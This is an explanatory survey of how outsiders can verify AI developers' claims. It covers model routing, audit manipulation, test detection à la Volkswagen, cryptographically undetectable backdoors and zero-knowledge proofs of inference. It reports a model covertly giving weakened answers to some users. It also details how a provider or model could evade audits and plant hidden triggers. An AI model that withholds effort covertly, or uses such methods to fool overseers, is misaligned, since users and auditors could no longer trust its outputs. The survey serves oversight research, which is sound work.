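# AI oversight without trusting the developer: what can be verified and what cannot

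## What an outside overseer has to take on trust

Companies that train large AI models publish their own accounts of how they tested each model and what safeguards they put around it. Regulators, auditors and customers rely on those accounts, mostly without an independent way to check them, because the company holds the model, runs most of the tests and often controls the computers that run the model for the public. Research on verification aims to reduce that reliance. It draws on cryptography, chip security and auditing to work out which statements about an AI system an outsider can confirm even when the company is lying or mistaken.

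The *developer* is the organisation that trains a model and makes claims about it. The *operator* controls the machines on which the model runs, and may be the developer, a cloud company or a reseller. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes these roles because one organisation often trains a model and another serves it. An *overseer* is anyone outside the developer who needs to check its claims. Most of those claims are about a set of *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

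### From the report to the reply

On June 9, 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, together with a long safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Suppose a regulator reads the report that week and in mid-August sends a question to the public service named Claude Fable 5. Everything on this list stands between the page and the answer, and the regulator can observe none of it directly:

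1. The weights that Anthropic's staff tested, as against other snapshots from the same training run.
2. The tests themselves: the questions, the grading, the number of attempts.
3. Anthropic's choice of which results to print.
4. The weights that the serving machines load, which could be the tested file, a later one, or a copy compressed to run more cheaply.
5. The system prompt (standing instructions that the operator puts ahead of the user's question) and any documents or tools that the service adds.
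6. The classifiers, smaller models that screen questions and answers, and the rule that sends a flagged question elsewhere.
7. The sampling settings, serving software and chips, all of which can shift a model's output.
8. Any company that carries the question and the answer, such as a reseller or the maker of an app.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, group the serving-side items into one *configuration*. They argue that a public model name does not identify a configuration the way a version number identifies a release of ordinary software. A security bulletin about version 1.4.2 of a program always refers to that version, whereas a finding about "Claude Fable 5" refers to whatever configuration the name leads to that day.

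That changed between June and August. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos, which is for vetted partners, lacks some of Fable's extra safeguards. Anthropic chose which of the two to evaluate for each test. It labelled the choice, but some of the scores describe a system that the public cannot query. Anthropic also found that the model had got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and fixed most of this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. A business that accesses the same weights elsewhere, with its own system prompt, presumably does not get that fix.

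The classifiers also changed, while the service kept the same name. At launch, questions flagged by the cybersecurity classifiers went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. By August 7, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), flagged biology questions were going to Claude Opus 5, and the company had retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its own tests. So in August, a regulator's question about toxicology would probably go to Opus 5, while a question about lab results would probably stay with Fable 5, though in June it might well have gone to another model.

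Some developers offer a more specific label than the model name. In one of its older interfaces, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attaches to replies a short code meant to identify the system that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from six OpenAI model names between March 11 and May 10, 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. The name with the fewest different codes, a dated snapshot of the kind that OpenAI documents as fixed, returned 37, and the name with the most returned 223. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code means, so these counts are not evidence that the weights changed. But with so many codes for each name, a regulator could not have used them to find out whether the weights had changed.

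### Deception, error and interference

When a report and a reply do not match, somebody may be lying, but the developer is only one candidate.

A *deceptive developer* knows that its claim is false. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a version that is hard to catch, in which a provider changes the system, then tunes the new one to give the old answers to the questions an auditor is likely to ask. The auditor then cannot tell from any number of queries whether the system has changed, because the provider has optimised against that kind of check.

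A *mistaken developer* publishes false claims that it believes are true. On June 25 Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card, which had described a change to one benchmark's grading that had not yet been applied to the runs whose scores it reported. The card's summary had also given the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as "low", where the body had "very low". The second error made the model look riskier than Anthropic thought it was, so self-interest does not explain it. Ordinary maintenance can cause errors too. If an operator updates a filter the day after an audit, the audit is out of date, and the person who signed it may never hear of the change.

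A *deceptive intermediary* can also fool both the developer and the overseer. Even if the developer's report is accurate and the overseer has read it properly, a host between them can serve a cheaper model under the same name or edit a question before it reaches the model. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the traffic of model services, includes such an adversary in its threat model. Ansari qualifies his main result to account for this possibility. He finds that fifteen of twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems while people use them already have a commercial technical basis in production, but this holds only if the deployer cooperates. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

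Bookkeeping catches much honest error, since a mistaken developer has good reason to compare files and re-run a test, but a dishonest developer will put false entries in the books. If an intermediary is dishonest, the developer and the overseer both want to detect the deception, and the developer can help by publishing a reference value for the overseer to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against companies "checking their own homework" and grade audits by AI Assurance Level. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception as well as error.

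### Five claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, tried to break trust in AI companies down into claims that outsiders could test. It defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments, a much looser standard than mathematical proof. It criticized the ethics principles that companies were publishing as non-binding and often too vague to assess. Its sample claims include a promise to follow stated rules on data use, which an inspector could check, and a promise to act in line with society's interests, which an inspector would struggle to check.

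"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" makes ten recommendations: four about institutions (such as outside auditing), three about software, and three about hardware (including security features for AI chips). It acknowledges in a footnote that "not all important claims admit verification". Whether a claim can be verified depends heavily on exactly what the developer has asserted.

An *identity claim* is a claim that a particular set of weights produced a particular reply. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found Fable 5 switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch was recorded in a separate log event and not in the response, so anyone who kept only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators reported "untouched" tasks alongside mixed ones.

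An *execution claim* is a claim that a stated program ran on a given input, for example that the biology classifier screened a particular question. If Fable 5 answers a medical question without switching models, an overseer can't tell from the answer whether the classifier ran and found nothing or didn't run at all.

An *evaluation claim* is a claim that somebody ran a reported test as described, on the model named. In December 2024, the system card for OpenAI's o1 reported that the model did worse on several tests than its preview version. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, conceding that some of the benchmark runs had not used the release version.

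Outside testers also have to trust the developer about which system they are testing. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the final one and a "railfree" one, through an interface that OpenAI ran. METR made its own measurements, but the interface returned text and not weights, so METR had to take OpenAI's word that it was testing the final version. Timing makes this worse. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, records that the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity trick for extracting hacking help, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, was unable to test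 that final configuration properly.

A *property claim* is a claim that a model has some general quality, such as being safe or containing no hidden behaviour. Tests can support such a claim but can't prove it, because no set of tests covers every input. In June Anthropic judged the risk from its model's own misbehaviour to be very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, dated September 1, raises that rating to low. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, a reason it had already discussed in an August risk report.

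A *completeness claim* is a claim that the developer has left out nothing relevant, such as a model, training run, log entry or failed test. Users can do little to check one, as Claude Fable 5 shows. At launch, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building frontier AI systems without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces the backlash to a paragraph in the 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic, apologised, and made the restriction visible. Critics could object because Anthropic had disclosed the practice. If it had left the paragraph out, everything else in the card could still have been true, and a user who got a poor answer would have had little reason to suspect that it was deliberately weakened. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol has a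 milder version of this problem, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it before publication. Nothing suggests that the team removed a finding, but readers have no way to tell whether it did.

The claims depend on each other. Ristea and Mavroudis split any statement that a system has property P into two assertions. The first is that somebody evaluated some configuration of the system and found P. The second is that later users reach that same configuration. If the second assertion is false, even a flawless evaluation is of little use to a regulator who relies on it later.

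### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Cryptography offers a few tools for holding a developer to what it has said. The simplest is the *hash*, a short value that a fixed public procedure computes from a file. SHA-256, a common procedure, gives a string of 64 characters whether the file holds one word or an enormous set of model weights. For a file containing only "hello", the string begins 2cf24dba. If the h is capitalised, it begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to build two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so for practical purposes equal hashes mean equal files.

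A *commitment* is a short published value that lets people check later that a file hasn't changed, without revealing the file itself. Suppose a developer writes an evaluation result to a file on Monday but wants to keep it private until Friday. It posts the file's hash as a commitment on Monday and releases the file on Friday. Anyone can then compute the hash of the released file and compare it with the posted one. If somebody changed a figure on Wednesday, the two hashes will differ.

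A hash does not hide contents that outsiders can guess. If the file held only "pass" or "fail", a reader could hash both words on Monday and see which one matched. The developer therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and releases that number on Friday too.

The same method works for weights. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and ties every later statement to that hash, so that a user can compare it with the expected one. In *Sable* (2026), a scheme for proving that a language model computed a reply correctly, a registry publishes the expected hash. Anyone can recompute it if the weights are public, but outsiders have to trust the registry if the weights are secret. Sable's proofs also reveal enough of the computation that a company using the present version to serve a secret model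 would end up publishing the model. Secret models would need a commitment that hides the weights throughout.

A *digital signature* is computed from a message by the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature therefore establishes who signed the message and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the message is true. The AEX proposal states that a signature from a malicious issuer proves only that this issuer signed, and that even an honest AEX signature does not prove which exact weights ran or that the service added no hidden prompt.

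### The software underneath

An overseer who checks a hash relies on the machine and the program that compute it. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. If the overseer checks Friday's file on a laptop, it includes the processor, the operating system, the hashing program, and the compiler that turned the program's source code into something the processor can run.

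The compiler is on that list because it can corrupt a program without leaving any trace in the source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). An attacker alters a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password that the attacker knows. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this, so the attacker adds another alteration, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes the alterations from the source. From then on, the clean source code yields a corrupted compiler, which yields a corrupted login program.

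Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from using untrusted code. He added that he could have planted his bug in the processor's microcode instead, and that such bugs are harder to find at lower levels.

Others later found a countermeasure to Thompson's attack, which David A. Wheeler worked out in a doctoral dissertation. The method is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare that output bit for bit with what the suspect compiler produces from that source. A match shows that the suspect compiler has no hidden alteration, unless both compilers carry the same one.

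### Where the trust goes

Wheeler's method still involves trust, but it replaces trust in one compiler with trust that two unrelated compilers have not been corrupted in the same way, which is much easier to believe. Most techniques for checking AI systems similarly replace one assumption with a more believable one.

In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell gives the example of asking an acquaintance he does not trust to run a program inside a secure enclave, a part of the chip that the machine's owner cannot look into. The acquaintance's word that the program ran there is worthless. The chip therefore provides an attestation, a statement signed with a key traceable to the chip's manufacturer. The overseer then relies on Intel, AMD or Nvidia instead of on the operator. Ristea and Mavroudis add that this does not protect against a provider who controls the whole attestation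 system.

Competition between servers can serve a similar purpose. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) includes a protocol in which two competing servers run the same model. If they disagree, the client can identify the correct output in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. If each round halves the disputed part of the computation, a million steps take about 20 rounds and a billion take about 30. The protocol does not detect an error if both servers give the same wrong output.

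*OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking that a provider trained a model as agreed, replaces trust in the provider with a long list of other assumptions. The customer must trust that nobody can alter commitments after they are posted, that the provider cannot predict the audits, that the pass mark is calibrated honestly, that evidence stays available, that participants follow their financial interest, and that a majority of the scheme's committee is honest.

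How much an overseer gains by trusting other parties instead of the developer depends on whether those parties would cheat together. If two parties would each cheat one time in twenty and decide independently, both cheat one time in four hundred. If one company pays them both, the figure could be close to one in twenty. This is why Brundage and his colleagues, writing about auditors in 2026, want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

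Occasionally, an overseer no longer needs to trust one of the parties at all. For example, anyone who recomputes Sable's reference value from public weights no longer has to trust the registry, only the machine that did the recomputing.

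## What testing from outside can and cannot establish

An overseer with no access to a developer's files or machines can still send questions to a model and read the replies. Auditors call this *black-box* access. It is the easiest kind to arrange, and the overseer can use simple probability to work out how much this testing can establish.

### Random checks

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction f of its replies, and an overseer checks n replies picked at random. One check misses the behaviour with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore

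1 − (1 − f)^n

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of a model's responses, an overseer who samples 300 responses independently has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.99^300, or about 0.049.

Rarer behaviours take many more checks to detect. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the number needed for a detection probability of 1 − η as ln(1/η)/f, where f is the fraction of replies that show the behaviour. For a 95% chance of detection, the overseer needs about 3/f checks, or 3,000 for a behaviour in one reply in a thousand and 3 million for one in a million. The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5 affected about 0.03% of traffic, so detecting it would have taken about 10,000 checks, assuming the tester recognised every deliberately weakened answer. A tester who recognised only half of them would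 have needed about 20,000.

If 300 checks turn up nothing, the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate of misbehavior is below 1%. That supports a modest property claim, but it does not show that the rate is zero. A service that gives a million replies a day could stay under 1% and still misbehave thousands of times. The same arithmetic applies to spot checks that recompute a sample of replies, and similar arithmetic applies to statistical tests of which model is answering.

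All of this holds only if the developer cannot tell a check from ordinary traffic and the checks come from the same mix of questions that people ask in practice. Otherwise, f may differ between the tests and actual use.

### A system that recognises the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of building cars that broke the first condition. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain diesel vehicles detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The software detected tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, which together "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific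 American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

The laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly. But f during a test was zero, and 1 − (1 − 0)^n is zero for every n, so regulators would have learned no more from ten thousand laboratory tests than from one. The EPA responded by changing the tests. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports that the agency warned manufacturers to expect additional evaluations designed to look for such software.

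A company that serves a model over the internet has more to go on than the angle of a steering wheel. It can see which account sent a question, and it may know the published benchmarks word for word. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, build this into the formula. Their auditor plants k questions whose proper answers it already knows, perhaps from using the public service. The provider falsifies m of the n answers in the audit, and q is the probability that a planted question looks like any other. The chance of catching the provider is then

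1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

If the provider can spot every planted question, those questions cannot catch it lying. Even well-disguised questions work poorly when the provider needs to lie only a few times. In an audit of 400 loan decisions, split evenly between two groups, the provider can hide a gap in approval rates that is one percentage point over the limit by changing two answers. If each planted question has an 80% chance of going unnoticed (q = 0.8), five planted questions catch this about 2% of the time, and fifty catch it about 18% of the time.

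Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit cases in a larger set of candidates. The provider answers the whole set, and the auditor retrieves a random subset of the answers by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic technique for fetching a database entry without revealing which one. Because the provider doesn't know which answers will be checked, it has to falsify many more of them. In calculations on three datasets, with candidate sets twice the size of the audits, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. In the most imbalanced dataset, where one group made up 8% of the cases, the chance stayed very small even with 50 planted questions. The provider still knows that the whole set belongs to an audit. It could keep a special model for audits, and the planted questions would reliably expose that only if their answers came from the service that the public uses.

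Meta may have done something of this kind to regulators in Japan. According to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation (Carrier Management, 2025), staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users typed to find scam ads in the Ad Library, Meta's public search tool for advertisements. They then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. This removed some real scams, but it also made the results that Meta believed regulators were viewing cleaner. A Meta spokesperson rejected the label "regulatory theatre" and attributed the removals to genuine enforcement (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

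### Tests that do not resemble use

The second condition can fail without anyone cheating. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow, then driven in a region with snow on nearly every trip.

Suppose snow falls on one test drive in 1,000 but on one real drive in five, and that the car either copes with snow or always fails in it. An evaluator who samples 100 test drives has about a 90% chance of seeing no snow. If none of them has snow, the results look the same for a car that never fails and for one that fails on a fifth of its real trips. Srivastava derives a lower bound on the error that applies to every way of scoring the results. If the trigger (here, snow) has probability ε in tests and δ in use, and L is the extra harm when it occurs, the expected error in the estimated risk after m tests is, in the worst case, at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.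 For the car, whose true failure rate is either 0% or 20%, the bound is 4.5 percentage points.

Choosing questions carefully helps when the overseer has some idea of where the trouble lies. For example, an overseer who thinks of snow as a possible trigger can test in snow. But Srivastava proves that if the triggers are scattered at random, m questions have at most an mε chance of hitting one, even if the tester uses the earlier answers to choose each new question.

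### Audits that a company can prepare for

Much of the theory of manipulated audits concerns yes-or-no classifiers and a simple measure of fairness, the difference in approval rates between two groups. The reasoning applies fairly naturally to other tests where a company knows what the auditor wants to see.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers an auditor who checks a company's answers against reference data to see whether they are believable as well as fair. If the company knows the reference data, it can always pass by finding a set of answers that is both. At least one such set must exist, because otherwise the auditor could have failed the company without asking it anything. Keeping the data private limits how much unfairness the company can hide. This argument implies that a public benchmark offers little protection against a deceptive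 developer, though it may still catch an honest developer's mistakes.

A company can also answer an auditor's questions honestly and then replace the model. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, where the new model must give the old answers to every question the auditor asked. They prove that if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no auditing strategy beats asking questions at random, because such a model's answer to one question doesn't constrain its answers to others. In their experiments, the highest-capacity models, which are also the ones in common use, were the hardest to audit.

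Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness can remain despite an audit. If N is the number of decisions the company would like to reverse, B is the number the auditor can check, and s is the size of the larger group, the company can always widen the gap between the groups by at least (N − B)/s. For example, a model might approve 200 loan applicants in each of two groups of 500. To favour one group as much as possible, the company would reverse the 300 refusals in that group and the 200 approvals in the other, so N is 500. If the auditor checks 300 of the 1,000 decisions, all of them among those 500, the company can still reverse 200 and widen the gap in approval rates from zero to 40 percentage points. If the auditor picks at random, the checks will cover only about 150 of the 500, which allows a gap of about 70 points. These worst cases assume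 that the company can produce any pattern of answers, and the real classifiers in the paper's experiments stayed below the bound.

Asking more questions shrinks this gap, but it does not help if the company answers the auditor from a separate system. European law requires some platforms to open dedicated interfaces for auditors. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that if such an interface is the auditor's only source, no number of questions will reveal that the answers were manipulated to meet the fairness threshold. METR was in a similar position when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's interface.

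The proposed remedy is a second source that the company does not control, such as what ordinary users see on their screens. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official interface and its public one. The two sources need not match perfectly. In a test on census data, with a matching method that was right 94.2% of the time, 127 cross-checks out of a budget of 750 queries were enough to detect manipulation with 70% probability. The auditor must measure the matching method's error rate independently, because a company that could influence that figure would inflate it until the manipulation looked like matching errors.

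A dishonest auditor can also undermine an audit. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) observes that work on gaming black-box audits generally assumes the auditor is honest. It studies a platform that colludes with the auditor to manipulate the result.

### What access to the inside adds

Godinot, Le Merrer and their co-authors hoped that their theorem would persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the full case in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and the standard choices miss unusual failures. Testers also cannot examine the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the model refused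 or a filter blocked its answer, so they don't know what would happen if the filter failed.

*White-box* access means full access to the model's weights and internal calculations, including the freedom to retrain it. An auditor can then compute which changes to an input make a failure more likely, instead of searching blindly. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of calculation on open models and transferring the result. Retraining exposes abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed, since a small number of harmful examples can undo much of that training. Casper and colleagues also describe how an auditor might look for evidence that a failure is absent, such as a chatbot pandering to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether a user had claimed to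 be liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence against pandering than any list of even-handed replies.

A further category, *outside-the-box* access, covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have found child-abuse material in them that earlier checks had missed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access and calls it the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong, though it is true if the auditor queries the same service as everybody else and the provider can't tell that it is being audited. Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and polluted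 less during them than on the road. The paper's claim that black-box access is a minimum is better supported, because an auditor who studies only the weights learns nothing about the prompts and filters that surround them in use.

Even an auditor who has examined a model's weights needs some way to know that the public service runs those weights. Because developers worry about leaks, Casper and his colleagues suggest remote interfaces that let auditors run white-box analyses without copying the model, or secure rooms on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors already work on site. With a remote interface, however, the analysis runs on the developer's machines, so the auditor has to trust that the developer is using the right model.

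Code and data do not settle a completeness claim either. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares a developer who edits a model's weights by hand with one who trains many models and submits whichever scores best on the audit. An auditor with both the code and the training data can detect the hand edits but not the selection, because re-running the code on the data reproduces the selected model exactly. The paper's suggested fix is for the developer to register in advance how it will choose a model, so that auditors can later compare that plan with the code and data. This analysis assumes that developers avoid outright fabrication for fear of the penalties.

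### Backdoors that full access may not reveal

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that only certain inputs trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get whatever decision it wants on any application by altering the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The bank's accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor because altered applications almost never appear among ordinary ones, so f in the sampling formula is close to zero.

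The paper proves two theorems about whether the bank could detect a backdoor. One covers a bank that can only query the model. It assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. Under it, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any model, and no efficient method of querying can distinguish the result from the original or find even one input on which the two differ. Seeing some altered applications does not help an outsider make new ones.

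The other theorem covers a bank that has everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, simple networks with one hidden layer trained with a method called random Fourier features. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that go into it. No efficient method can tell the backdoored network from a clean one if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar problems.

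A property claim such as "this model contains no hidden behaviour" may therefore remain unsettled even for an auditor with full white-box access. The paper concludes that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. The white-box proof shows that no general-purpose detector can exist. It does not cover the large language models now in commercial use, which leaves open whether auditors could find the backdoors that someone might plant in a chatbot in practice.

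Later work includes both stronger undetectability results and some results that favour the defender. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks, even against a detector with unlimited computing power. It also describes a 2024 construction that applies to some language models, but only under much stronger cryptographic assumptions and only if the clean models used for comparison also contain scrambled circuits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, studies triggers that are chosen at random. Given realistic limits on computing power, defending against them is easier than learning the task from scratch, but impossible for models rich enough to contain deliberately scrambled programs.

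Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result about attackers who work only through the labels on poisoned training examples. The training procedure that taught the model to recognise the trigger can teach a defender's copy to do the same. A defender with access to the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the trigger rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it either. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together or both stayed at chance. This helps an honest developer whose data somebody else has poisoned, as long as the developer can collect examples of the trigger. It does not apply to a developer who writes to the weights directly or controls the randomness of training, which is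 the kind of developer an outside overseer has most reason to worry about.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences against backdoors work without anyone having to find the backdoor first. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a program that adds numbers within a fixed range, wrapping round at the end, and gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add x and y safely, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. That takes three calls to the program, so the answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which sums the program gets wrong.

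The paper proves that similar methods can neutralise backdoors in a machine-learning model using only queries. The methods work where the correct answers have a simple structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. A tax-fraud score might be close enough to such a function, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a chatbot's answer to a medical question.

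The 2022 backdoor paper had already suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the results, which masks small alterations. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger alteration. The bank could also demand proof that training ran as agreed. Since tampering with the random numbers used in training is enough to plant a backdoor, the bank would have to supply those numbers itself or get them from several parties, at least one of them honest. It would also need to know the right training procedure in advance, and a customer who is paying for the developer's expertise usually doesn't.

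## Cryptographic proofs that a committed model produced a reply

Cryptography can give an outsider evidence about which weights a public service runs. For a given reply, the provider can supply a *zero-knowledge proof* of *inference* (running a trained model to get a reply). This is a file that lets anyone check that the model the provider committed to produced the reply, without seeing the weights. The overseer has to trust only some mathematics and the program that checks the proof, not the provider or a chip manufacturer.

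The difficulty is that making a proof takes far more computation than writing the reply. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype whose proofs for a large model take roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. Few companies would use that much computation to prove every reply, but some might do so for a sample.

### From weights to equations

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, in a form that lets later proofs refer to the weights without revealing them.

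For each request, the provider runs the model and records every intermediate number in a *trace*. For a single artificial neuron with weights 3 and 5 and inputs 2 and 4, the trace would be 6, 20 and 26, which can be checked with three equations: 3 × 2 = 6, 5 × 4 = 20 and 6 + 20 = 26. A language model needs vastly more equations of this kind, and some of its steps, such as taking exponentials, are not sums or products. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses lookup arguments, which can handle such steps by showing that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

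An overseer who checked the equations one at a time would need as long as the model itself took, and would see the weights. The provider therefore rolls all the equations into one. In simplified form, let e₁, e₂, …, eₙ be the errors, meaning the left side minus the right side of each equation, and define

E(r) = e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … + eₙrⁿ⁻¹

If every equation holds, E(r) is zero for every r. If any equation fails, E is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so it equals zero for at most n − 1 values of r. The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime p, where this limit on the number of zeros still applies. A checker who picks r at random from the p possible values therefore misses the error with probability at most (n − 1)/p. With a trillion equations and p around 2¹²⁸, that probability is less than one in 10²⁶.

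The provider still has to show that E(r) is zero without listing the errors. DeepProve uses the *sum-check protocol*, a standard method for checking very long sums. Each round halves the number of terms, so a trillion terms take about 40 rounds.

The provider must fix its trace before it learns r, or it could choose errors that cancel out at that value. In a live exchange, the checker sends r once the trace is fixed. For a proof that anyone can check later, the provider commits to the trace and derives r by hashing everything it has committed to. A cheating provider can change the trace and hash again to get a new r, but each attempt has one chance in 10²⁶ of passing the check, so this is infeasible.

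### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Cryptographers ask for three properties in such a proof. *Completeness* (unrelated to completeness claims) means that an honest provider can make a proof that passes if its committed model did produce the reply. *Soundness* means that a dishonest provider has only a tiny chance of getting the checker to accept a false statement. *Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. The formal test is whether someone who has never seen the weights could produce files that look just like real proofs if given a freedom that real provers lack, such as choosing the random challenges.

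Soundness protects the overseer, while the other two properties protect the provider. A system can have one without the others. *Sable* aims for soundness for bit-exact inference but does not provide zero knowledge. Its proofs are 106 to 477 MiB in size and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core.

Zero-knowledge proofs also do not protect the user's privacy. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves a model's computation layer by layer and hides the weights from whoever checks the proof, but the provider still reads the prompt.

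### From zkLLM to FlashProve

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, generated a proof for Llama-2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, in 803 seconds on one A100 chip. The proof may not have covered the whole inference, since Gailly and colleagues write that zkLLM dealt only with particular components, such as the softmax step that turns a model's scores into probabilities.

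DeepProve covers every token of a reply (a token is a word or a piece of one). Once the reply exists, the system certifies that the model would have written that sequence, which takes much less computation than re-enacting the writing one token at a time. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the proving speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

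Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve on November 2, 2026. The company's Frontier Red Team built the system with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights.

Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, so only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights are active for any one token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the proving work grows with the number of active weights, not the total. The weights also stream in from ordinary memory, so one Nvidia H100 chip is enough, with 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of memory.

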